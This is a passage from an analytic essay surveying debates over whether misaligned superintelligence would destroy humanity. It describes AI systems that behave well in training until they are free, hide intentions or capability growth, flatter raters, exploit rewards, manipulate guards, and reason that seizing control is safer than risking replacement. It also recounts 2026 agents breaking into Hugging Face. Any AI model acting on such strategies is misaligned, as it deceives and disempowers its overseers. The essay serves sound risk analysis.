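The earlier example of a design with 20 fatal faults shows what chances to learn are worth. The engineers have a 95% chance of catching each fault before launch, so they catch them all only about 36% of the time. Now suppose that they can also hold three rehearsals, each of which reveals half of the faults they have missed so far. The chance of missing a particular fault falls from 5% to 0.05 × (1/2)³, or 0.625%, and the chance that none remains at launch is

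(1 − 0.00625)²⁰ ≈ 0.88

This assumes that every fault can show up in a rehearsal. If some faults appear only at full power, rehearsals cannot reveal them, and the engineers still have a 5% chance of missing each one.

| Faults that appear only at full power | Success with three rehearsals | Success with unlimited rehearsals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 88% | 100% |
| 4 of 20 | 74% | 81% |
| 10 of 20 | 56% | 60% |
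| 20 of 20 | 36% | 36% |

These figures are invented, but they show why Christiano and Yudkowsky can agree that there is a first critical try and disagree about how it will end. Christiano expects most of the important faults to appear in weaker systems, while Yudkowsky expects at least some fatal ones to appear only when an AI could take over. If ten faults appear late, even unlimited extra rehearsals would raise the chance of success only from 56% to 60%.

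Rehearsals might also help with faults that they never reveal directly. If the engineers learned enough about the design from rehearsals to catch 99% of the late faults instead of 95%, the chance of success with ten late faults would rise from 56% to 85%. But late faults might be harder to catch than early ones. If the engineers caught only 80% of them, the chance of success would fall to about 10%. The chance of success therefore depends on how well the lessons from early faults apply to late ones, as well as on how many late faults there are.

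One commenter on the 2026 essay defends Yudkowsky's view that the question is whether people will learn enough, not whether they will learn anything. On this reading, a single important difference between weaker AIs and superintelligence would probably be fatal. Optimists must think either that there will be few such differences or that people could survive several. This defense is fair to Yudkowsky, but it does not show that people will learn too little. Marks complains that Yudkowsky often explains how preparation with weaker AIs could fail but seldom discusses the best reasons to expect it to work.

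One reason for this view is that a dangerous kind of misalignment may be manageable whether it appears early or late. If it appears in weak AIs, researchers can study it there, and if it appears only in strong ones, people can first do a great deal of safety research using AIs that don't yet have it. Using AIs this way works best if they are capable enough to help for a long period before the problem appears. It works badly if the same increase in ability makes an AI both useful for the hardest research and dangerous.

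## The view that trained AI would not turn out hostile

If a superintelligence's aims are acceptable from the start, it matters much less how many chances people get to correct it. Cappelen and colleagues use the term "alignment survival story" for the outcome in which AI becomes extremely powerful but humanity survives because people align it. Some optimists go further and expect alignment by default, meaning the training that companies already do for commercial reasons will be roughly enough to align AI.

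Both groups reject the fourth premise, that a superintelligence's aims will be wrong by default. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise by claiming that acceptable goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, and that training is bad at producing them. An optimist can accept the first claim and still expect training to produce acceptable goals.

An AI is "hostile" in the sense that matters here if its aims leave no room for people, whatever its attitude to them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, objected in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book that existing AIs have shown no malice. *more reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a round-up of reviews, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect indifference, like that of builders who pour concrete over an anthill.

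### Counting goals

The counting argument for the fourth premise runs as follows:

1. Very many goals would lead an AI to behave well in training.
2. Only a few of those goals would be acceptable in an AI powerful enough to do whatever it liked.
3. Training does not favour the acceptable goals over the others.
4. So the AI will probably end up with an unacceptable goal.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that this kind of reasoning would also prove that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose developers train a network on labelled photographs of cats and dogs, then show it 1,000 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with perfect answers on the old ones. Fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁰ of these labels at least 900 of the new photographs correctly. By this reasoning, the network should do no better than chance, but such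 networks routinely get well over 900 right. Training evidently does not pick at random from everything that fits the data. segyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, makes a similar point about phone autocorrect, which works although there are far too many possible corrections to check them all.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a simpler comparison in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He wrote that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this is little evidence about whether he would hit it if he aimed. Harms agrees that the number of possible goals proves nothing by itself, and thinks the argument also needs the claim that training pushes only weakly towards acceptable ones.

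That seems right, so the argument depends almost entirely on the third step. But the photographs do not show that this step is false, because the network's new pictures were much like the ones it was trained on, and its developers rewarded exactly what they wanted. A superintelligence would face situations unlike any in its training, and its developers might have rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted.

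### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to illustrate how an AI could end up with goals its developers didn't intend. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. It produced people who enjoy sex and sweet food, because for most of human history those tastes led to more surviving children. People then invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories, which let them satisfy those tastes without the reproductive benefit. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them in the ancestral environment grew large as technology improved. He expects small flaws in a weak AI's goals to grow similarly once it becomes smarter.

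*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes an older version of the argument, which adds that learning about genetic fitness doesn't make people eat for its sake. They still enjoy good food, and would resist anyone who tried to take away that enjoyment and have them calculate their fitness instead.

Jacob Cannell objects in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that if evolution was "trying" to make things that make many copies of themselves, humans are an enormous success, with more than eight billion alive. But within a few generations of reliable contraception, birth rates in more than half of the world's countries have fallen too low to keep the population steady without immigration. The population figure shows how well human tastes have served reproduction so far, while Soares's argument is about what happens as people gain more options.

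Another objection, from one commenter on the debate, is that a training run should be compared to a single human lifetime, and evolution to the whole field of AI research. Evolution shaped the brain's reward system, and each person then learned what to value from the pleasures and pains of a lifetime. People's values follow the rewards they experience more closely than they follow genetic fitness. The match is still imperfect, since many people would refuse a drug they knew would feel wonderful, but the gap is smaller than the contraception example suggests.

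Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because developers choose what to reward. If someone bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he would expect the results to be friendly across the range of present human behaviour. If the friendliest and smartest of them carefully continued the programme, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond human ability. This comparison is better, but a critic points out that it leaves out the last step, in which an AI goes from having few options to having many. Nobody can test how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because the person would not believe the test was real.

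### What developers can do that evolution could not

MacAskill thinks evolution is a fine way to explain to a layperson that training need not produce what it rewards, but a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. Evolution has no foresight, so it could not select for creatures that would still maximise their fitness in modern environments. Developers can try to prepare a model for new situations by testing it in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also shape one mind in detail, whereas evolution could only select among random variants. They have some ability to look inside the network, and they can train against a desire for power, which evolution often favoured.

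*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly denies that there is a sharp line between AIs that developers "grow" and software that they "craft". Nobody fully understands the tens of millions of lines of code in Microsoft Windows, and people still find serious security holes in it, but its makers can shape it and customers can use it. Developers also have far more control over a chatbot than parents have over a child, since a company that wants a coding assistant gets one, while parents who want their child to become a doctor sometimes end up with an artist.

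In a reply to MacAskill, Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepts that developers have tools that evolution lacked, but doubts that the tools will be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He also says the argument does not depend on the comparison with evolution. In his view, training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives that happen to balance out in good performance, and current models show signs of such a mix of drives, including some strange ones. He adds that when developers fix a fault, they usually suppress the symptom without finding the cause, so a model that has learned to refuse a request in English might comply with it in Portuguese.

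A defender of the book adds that MacAskill's summary leaves out half of its case. The book uses the evolution example only to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that some complications will stay hidden until an AI has thought for a long time, revised its own views or built other AIs. They write that if every complication appeared early and had an easy solution, only a fool's AI would kill everyone. MacAskill's tools are a good answer to the evolution comparison alone, but they help less against faults that nobody can yet observe.

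*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a tendency to pursue secret goals would be very unlikely to stay hidden, because it would grow over several generations of AI and some of those AIs would act on it clumsily. A critic replied that AIs can reliably hide their intentions at a lower level of ability than they need to take over. If the gap between those levels is large, researchers can study only the schemers that are bad at hiding, and those may differ in important ways from the rest. The critic's argument assumes that AIs would be willing to wait, perhaps for a later generation to act on their behalf. An AI with selfish goals and a short working life would have little reason to wait.

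### Three goals that earn the same reward

In CoinRun, going to the coin and running to the end of the level earned the same reward, because the coin was always at the end. Over 100,000 such levels, an AI with either goal would collect 100,000 coins. If the developers move the coin in 2% of the levels, an AI that runs to the end collects only about 98,000, and training begins to favour going to the coin.

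However, moving the coin does not rule out an AI that goes for the coin in training but runs to the end of the level after its release.

| Goal | Training, coin at the end | Training, coin moved | After release, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Gets it | Gets it | Gets it |
| Run to the end | Gets it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Go to the coin in training, then run to the end | Gets it | Gets it | Misses it |

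Training scores cannot distinguish the goal in the top row from the one in the bottom row. The bottom one is far-fetched in CoinRun, because the AI cannot tell training from release and has no reason to treat them differently. A more capable AI may notice when people are testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. If it also has some other long-term goal, it has a reason to behave well until it is free, because its developers would otherwise retrain it.

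This shows that such an AI is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one. Adding an exception to a goal makes it more complicated, and the cat and dog photographs suggest that training often avoids needless complications. But the simplest goal isn't always the intended one. If a network's only input is pixels, running right until it meets a wall may well be easier to learn than recognising a coin.

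With language models, unlike in CoinRun, the intended goal can also score lower than another goal. Suppose people rate a model's answers and prefer flattery to the truth in 5% of cases. A model that always tells the truth wins their approval 95% of the time, while one that tells them whatever they like to hear wins it every time. Because the scores themselves are flawed, more training will make the problem worse. Developers can correct the scores once they notice the flattery, but as AIs take on harder work, people will find it harder to tell which answers deserve approval.

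### Learning from human writing

Unlike the AI in CoinRun, which started with no idea what a coin was, a language model learns concepts such as kindness, promises and harm from human writing during pretraining. Optimists think this makes alignment much easier, because later training only has to make the model act on concepts it already has. The AI writer John Pressman even says that people have solved the problem of loading human values into a machine, though he still thinks humanity is on course to fail badly. *more reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies* considers Pressman's claim a great exaggeration, but considers the problem less difficult than Yudkowsky and Soares do, for reasons related to his.

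The usual answer is that an AI can understand human values without sharing them, just as a con artist may understand trust better than the victim does. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue any text, so it can write a murderer's lines as well as a nurse's. Later training determines which character it will play, and that training can go wrong in odd ways. For example, models trained to write insecure code also behaved maliciously on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

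The answer is correct, but the optimists can still point to progress on an older worry, that nobody could describe human values precisely enough for a machine to follow them. That worry is much smaller now that a model can judge whether a plan is cruel about as well as most people can. The remaining problem is to make that judgement govern what the model does, including when it is no longer imitating anyone.

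Human writing is also a mixed example for an AI to learn from. A commenter on a 2026 essay about ruthless AI suspects that the idea of minds being nice by default appeals mainly to people with unusually nice friends, and notes that powerful people are often ruthless. Another commenter finds this encouraging, since it would mean that laws and customs restrain ruthless people fairly well and might do the same for AIs. But laws work partly because no criminal can outwit everyone else, and a superintelligence might be able to.

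The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that nobody can build a complicated final goal into a superintelligence in advance, so it will have to learn its goal, and that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about what to aim for. He finds hope in the possibility that ethical reasoning might then influence that goal. Such reasoning helps if the machine begins with some concern for getting the answer right by human standards, but if it begins with a different standard, careful reasoning will only help it apply that standard consistently.

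### What present behaviour is worth as evidence

Chatbots mostly do what people ask. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that they would not have hundreds of millions of users if developers could not shape them into useful products. MacAskill thinks there is plenty of evidence that AIs sometimes do things their users did not want, but little evidence that they try to take over.

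Bensinger replies that a weak AI can behave well enough to keep its customers without being aligned in the way a superintelligence would need to be. He quotes OpenAI, which wrote in 2023 that its alignment techniques relied on people supervising AI, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Another critic wants models to almost never fail at the safety tasks they are already capable of, such as not lying in their written reasoning and not deleting a customer's code. The critic complains that optimists ask people to trust the methods on hard cases when the methods do not yet fully work on easy ones.

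Good behaviour counts against the most pessimistic account of training. If training produced goals more or less at random, systems that have learned to plan and use tools would probably behave much more strangely than they do. Good behaviour is weaker evidence about the last column of the CoinRun table, because few models have had a realistic chance to gain power at people's expense. The record also no longer consists only of harmless mistakes, as the incidents of 2026 show.

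### The argument for ruthless superintelligence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that today's language models are not ruthless, but he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he starts from the fact that an AI choosing its actions at random could never build a successful company or found a new science. Something must explain how an AI finds the rare actions that work, and he thinks there are only two possible explanations in practice.

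One explanation is imitation, where an AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes believes language models get nearly all their abilities this way, so they inherit the ordinary decency of the people they imitate. The other is what he calls consequentialism, where the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. This search turns harmless-sounding aims into dangerous ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a goal of making the human's happiness as likely as possible, which might mean drugging them by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

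Byrnes says researchers who built such systems before language models became dominant know this from experience, and cites a 2020 DeepMind post on how AIs exploit their instructions. In one of DeepMind's examples, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

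Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless whether or not it comes from language models. He thinks language models will never get far beyond what people already know if they remain imitators, and that someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method. If someone does get language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks it will be because the models have become consequentialists.

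Byrnes defends the claim about imitation by imagining millions of AIs sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without outside help. To do the same, the AIs would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would have to judge ideas by what works, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. He grants that language models have deep knowledge, but he thinks they learn what a student knows before and after a month of study, not how to make that kind of progress on a new subject.

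A critic in the comments objected that humans are consequentialists too, since they plan and invent, but are mostly not ruthless because they have social instincts. An AI that begins by imitating people might keep something like those instincts while it learns to pursue goals. The critic also doubts that imitation limits an AI's abilities so much, because a really good imitation of humans would include their ability to invent things. Developers now do a growing share of training by reinforcement, so papers that credit pretraining with most of a model's abilities may soon be out of date. Yet the same critic expects that developers would probably make their AIs ruthless by accident, unless they knew exactly what they were doing or were very lucky.

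Much depends on how quickly the human influence fades. Suppose, as an illustration, that selection for success replaced 1% of what remained each year and the AIs did nothing to stop it. About 37% would be left after a century, but only 0.004% after a thousand years. AIs that still cared about people after the first century could keep only successors that also cared and new ideas consistent with that care. Byrnes makes a good case that pressure to succeed at long tasks works against a humane character, especially where cheating helps and nobody notices. He has not shown that the pressure must erode that character before an AI is capable enough to resist.

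### How good the alignment would have to be

Neither side requires perfect alignment. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that all he wanted was a justified belief that a powerful AI "will not kill literally everyone". The two sides disagree about how far an AI's goals can be from the intended ones before it fails that standard.

Yudkowsky's early essays warned about near misses, such as a future with love and happiness but no music. He now thinks current methods are too crude to come that close, according to a remark Bensinger quotes. He expects them to produce goals that look roughly right in training but are best satisfied by something quite different outside it. For example, an AI that learned to value smiling customers would be pleasant to deal with in a shop, but if it could rearrange the world, it might find that the way to produce the most smiles involves no customers.

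MacAskill distinguishes imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment, and thinks present AIs show only the first. Harms initially answered that any imperfectly aligned AI powerful enough to disempower people would cause a catastrophe. He later thought of an exception from his own research on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. A new employee who makes many mistakes but reports them and takes advice will gradually improve, while one who makes few mistakes but hides them may do lasting damage. Similarly, an AI that was close enough to corrigible might let people remove its remaining faults. Harms doubts that companies will be careful enough to build such an AI, and considers any attempt seriously dangerous.

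MacAskill also describes a superintelligence that values only paperclips but dislikes gambling with resources. It might prefer a guaranteed salary to a risky attempt to take over. Suppose that the salary is worth 90% as much to this AI as owning the world, and that a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. If it is sure that people will pay, it will attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 90%. If it thinks there is only an 80% chance that they will pay, the threshold falls to

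0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

An AI that didn't mind risk and valued the world at a million times its salary would attempt a takeover even if the chance of success were one in a million. So a badly misaligned AI could still be safe to employ if it is easily satisfied, people keep their promises to it, and a takeover is hard.

Bensinger and Harms reply that leaving people in charge is also a gamble for the AI, because people might replace it or build a more aggressive rival, so seizing control could be the cautious choice. Bensinger adds that a weak AI's promise will not bind it once it is confident of winning. A commenter who was writing a paper on the idea with MacAskill conceded that it works only while an AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. The commenter hopes moderately powerful AIs will think so for long enough to do much of the safety research needed before stronger ones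 arrive.

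## The view that a misaligned superintelligence would not destroy humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence whose aims leave no room for people would easily win any conflict with humanity. In a passage that Kraus quotes, they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Some critics doubt that the AI could win. Others think it could win but would have reasons not to fight, or would leave people alive afterwards.

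### Limits to foresight

A superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics, and some physical systems are hard to predict no matter how intelligent the predictor is. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) start with Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the whole future if it knew every force and the position of every object. They reply that nobody can know the present exactly, and that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so approximate knowledge of the present does not give approximate knowledge of the future.

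Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day. If the error starts at e₀, then after t days it is e₀ × 2ᵗ, and it reaches a limit L, beyond which the forecast is useless, after

t = log₂(L / e₀) days

With thermometers accurate to 0.01 °C and a limit of 10 °C, the forecast lasts about 10 days (log₂ 1,000). Thermometers 1,000 times as accurate would extend it to 20 days, and ones a million times as accurate to 30. A forecast for a year ahead would need an initial error of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ °C, which no instrument could achieve. The doubling time here is invented, but Heninger and Johnson also put the limit for real weather simulations at about 10 days. After that, the simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

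A smarter forecaster could design better instruments and equations, but each large improvement would extend the forecast by only a few days. Heninger and Johnson add that nobody could remove the error completely, because quantum uncertainty about single atoms can eventually grow into uncertainty about large objects.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, takes the argument further by comparing chess with pinball. Machines plan chess moves far better than people do, but in pinball neither can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. A machine might still beat a person at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board, but not by predicting the ball's path further ahead.

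Chaos rules out some extravagant stories about superintelligence. In one, an AI in a sealed box says something that slightly changes a researcher's tone in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly machines. No intelligence could calculate such a chain in advance, but AI Impacts admits that few people's fears depend on this story.

Manipulation is a more important case. An AI might try to copy a guard's brain into a computer, test thousands of speeches on the copy and use the one that makes the guard open the door. There is good reason to doubt this method, because parts of the brain appear to be chaotic, and AI Impacts thinks even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. But con artists manipulate people without copying their brains, because much human behaviour is regular enough for rules of thumb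 to work. AI Impacts suggests using how well people can brainwash one another as a rough guide to the limits of persuasion, but had not looked into it.

AI Impacts gives three reasons for caution about how far the argument goes. Many systems that people care about have so many variables that nobody can prove they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, as when city planners keep traffic flowing smoothly. And people can sometimes steer a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead, for example by seeding clouds and adjusting the plan every day as errors build up.

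AI Impacts also rejects a stronger conclusion by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman think intelligence matters less for long-term plans, where nobody can predict the details. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts answers that chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, that trade off against intelligence. It adds that people are bad at many things that are predictable in principle, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

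The argument from chaos is therefore strong only against plans that depend on a long series of exact predictions. It is weak against a plan such as releasing a contagious virus, because whoever releases it does not need to know who will catch it or when.

### Institutions, experiments and slow adoption

Even a correct plan takes time to carry out. Suppose a project to develop a new weapon would take people nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about three days but would still have to wait a year for the experiments. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would replace many experiments with simulations, learn more from existing data, design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. If these methods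 cut the waiting by 90%, the project would take about 40 days. Kraus accepts that the gains could be very large but doubts that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

An AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would not last long if it killed them all now. This gives it a reason to wait until robots can do that work, and possibly to help people build the robots.

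The best-known case for a slow and manageable transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each happen at their own speed, and therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They envision people and organisations staying in control of advanced AI, with the work of controlling it making up a growing part of many jobs.

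In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the costs are obvious. A more capable computer would not by itself change the rules, budgets and habits that keep the old equipment in place. They also claim that people could control AI without aligning it, and that this does not seem "particularly hard".

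Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to forecasting and persuasion, two skills that would be useful in a takeover. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason for evolution to make humans nearly perfect at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from huge amounts of calculation. Chaos supports the idea that forecasting accuracy has a limit, but it does not show that trained people are already close to that limit.

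Two replies accept that change may be slow at first. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects would not make AI continuous with past technologies. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out that the obstacles to adoption can change. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China create special economic zones without some of the usual restrictions because each fears falling behind. Companies that expect large profits also have a reason to press for fewer obstacles.

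A bigger difficulty is that slow adoption protects people only from an AI that needs to be adopted. A hacker can break into a hospital's computers in an afternoon, even if the hospital takes ten years to redesign its work around AI. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan stress that attackers can cause harm without going through organisational adoption. They say their case for safety from misuse rests instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on making society more resilient by spreading defences widely rather than relying on a single barrier. They were replying to Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought AI was abnormal in creating dangers that even its developers do not foresee.

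The physicist Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, doubts that institutions will always adapt in time. He agrees that societies usually deal with dangerous inventions by responding to problems as they appear, and that this will work well in the short term. But this approach depends on the dangers growing slowly enough for institutions to respond. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, citing his expertise in explosives.

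Nielsen also describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. According to a historian he cites, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. This gap suggests that having a weapon is very different from using it effectively. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would supply the competence the cult lacked, even if it were only obeying orders. A misaligned superintelligence could use that competence for its own purposes.

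Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their position somewhat since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem". They think known methods would have prevented that attack, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, before anyone adopts a system. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

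Kapoor and Narayanan still think progress is continuous enough for people to respond. The agents misbehaved visibly while they were far from being able to cause serious harm, and they were bad at hiding their traces. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest in it and governments hold companies liable for what their agents do. This position is reasonable for present agents but less reassuring about a superintelligence. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and do not try to say what would follow the advanced but limited AI they discuss. Someone who grants that a superintelligence exists can accept much of what they say about the years before it and still fear what happens once it arrives.

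Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes the same general approach. Its two writers, who claim no special knowledge of AI, have spent much of their careers questioning apocalyptic claims about the environment. They want people to examine each route to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind it, and they expect new risks to look more like old ones than people admit. Describing a route in detail helps defenders. Kraus notes that the story of Sable, the escaping AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contains many steps that people could make harder, for example by protecting the AI's weights from theft and tightening security at biological laboratories. But even if people closed every route they could think of, any that only the AI had thought of would remain open.

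### Trade, law and compromise

A superintelligence able to defeat humanity might still gain more from cooperation. In the debate *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host and former investment banker (not the computer scientist), gives economic reasons for confidence. He thinks many players will compete in AI, and that no single AI can take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. His argument rests partly on the hope that rival AIs will check one another and partly on the claim that an AI would have to buy what it needs.

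Comparative advantage, a well-known idea in economics, gives a reason to expect trade between unequal partners. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 reports or make 100 repairs, while a person can write one report or make one repair. The AI is better at both, but it could write ten reports in the time it takes to make one repair, while the person could write only one. If the AI gives the person five reports in exchange for a repair, the AI ends up with five more reports than if it had made the repair itself, and the person ends up with four more than if they had spent the hour writing.

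This shows that trade can be better for the AI than ignoring people, but not that it is better than taking what they own. Suppose feeding the person takes one field, and solar panels on that field could power computers that write 50 reports an hour. The person's hourly repair is worth at most ten reports to the AI, so it would rather have the field. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor was invented, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

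People can own a field because the law protects them, and an AI might have its own reasons to respect the law. An AI that could own money and enforce contracts would lose something if the courts collapsed. Similarly, many people who could get away with robbery benefit from living in a country where robbery is rare. But this reason weakens as the AI grows stronger, because an AI that can defend its property better than any court no longer needs the courts.

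The case for compromise is more general, since fighting usually destroys things that both sides want. Suppose an AI and humanity both want resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost the AI a and humanity h. The AI can expect p − a from fighting, while humanity can expect 1 − p − h. Both sides would therefore prefer any settlement that gives the AI a share x where

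p − a < x < p + h

If the AI has a 60% chance of winning and war would cost each side 10% of what is at stake, both sides prefer a settlement that gives the AI between 50% and 70% to fighting. If the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and war would cost each side 0.1%, a compromise is still possible, but the AI will insist on at least 99.8%, leaving humanity with at most 0.2%.

The settlement also has to last, and Bensinger's warning about a weak AI's promises applies here. People who expect the AI to grow stronger and break the agreement might prefer to fight early, and an AI that expects this might hide how quickly it is improving. Trade and compromise therefore look most promising while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, which is also when a war would be most destructive, and much less promising once the AI no longer needs anything people have.

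### An AI that cares a little

A tiny share could still be enough to live on. The Earth's radius R is about 6,370 km and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 million km, so the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy output, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its sunlight. The 0.2% share in the last example would be over four million times as much energy as the Earth receives now.

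Some people therefore hope that even a badly misaligned AI would spare humanity if it cared slightly about people. Suppose it valued human survival a millionth as much as everything it could do with the Sun's whole output. Sparing people would then be worth about 2,200 times as much to the AI as the sunlight it gave up. Such slight concern is much easier to achieve than full alignment, and an AI that learned from human writing might pick up some of it even if its main goals were strange.

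The argument fails if the AI does not care about humans at all. A builder who does not care about ants will not move an anthill, even if moving it would cost only a few dollars.

Lost sunlight may also be only a small part of the downside of sparing people. If people who kept their freedom had a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that took everything from the AI, that risk alone would cancel the value of sparing them in the example above. But the AI could remove the risk without killing people. It could take away their computers and weapons and leave them their farms, and the effort would probably be manageable for a superintelligence.

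An AI with a whole solar system could easily spare one planet, but at first it would have only the Earth, and any delay might let a rival catch up. The first people to settle in New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a couple of centuries, though their much richer descendants might pay a great deal to have it back. An AI's slight concern for people would likewise have to restrain it in its first years, when restraint would set it back the most.

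People's treatment of other animals is mixed evidence for this view. They have set aside about a sixth of the world's land as protected areas, which suggests that slight concern can achieve a lot when acting on it requires little sacrifice. They have also wiped out hundreds of species, often because they wanted the land for something else.

Finally, an AI may not value people as they are. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* describes the bad ending of *AI 2027* as one in which humanity is probably either "Corgi-ized" or extinct. "Corgi-ized" seems to mean changed into contented pets, as breeders turned wolves into corgis. An AI that liked having something human-shaped around might prefer such pets to present-day humans.

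### Death, loss of control and a diminished future

An AI that disarmed people and left them their farms would have taken over the world without killing anyone. Writers on AI risk often use the same words for outcomes that differ this much. At least three need separating:

- Everyone dies, or so many people die that humanity never recovers.
- People survive but permanently lose control, and an AI decides how they live, perhaps very badly.
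- People have also lost control for good, but they live tolerable or even pleasant lives with a small part of what they might have had.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean death, as their book's title makes clear. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's widely quoted estimate is also of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Nielsen uses "existential" for threats of extinction and "catastrophic" for events that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. He discusses the two together because a catastrophe could eventually lead to extinction through war or the collapse of infrastructure.

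Others consider the loss of control itself a catastrophe. The power-seeking argument that Thorstad criticises ends in permanent disempowerment, whether or not anyone dies. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so keeping humans in comfortable captivity could qualify. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He wants all humans to have more power over their lives, so he would object even to a benevolent AI ruler.

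Kapoor and Narayanan object to treating rogue agents as catastrophic in themselves. They want people to name specific harms, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and build defences against them. Prakash Narayanan has the narrowest idea of doom. He gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon, but still puts the chance of doom at zero. Someone who thinks a person does not survive the move to silicon would call that outcome extinction.

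Whether a diminished future is a catastrophe depends partly on what it is compared with. Some people who expect misaligned AI to take over think it might leave humanity one of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. That would be vastly more than people have today, but someone who thinks humanity could have settled all of those galaxies would see it as the loss of almost everything.

The arguments from trade and slight concern support the expectation that people would survive better than the expectation that they would stay in charge. An AI that spares people has good reason to make sure they can never threaten it. The difference between losing control and dying matters to anyone whose main fear is death, and billions of lives may depend on it. Many people already live tolerable lives under governments they cannot remove, but those governments can fall, while a superintelligence might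 last indefinitely.

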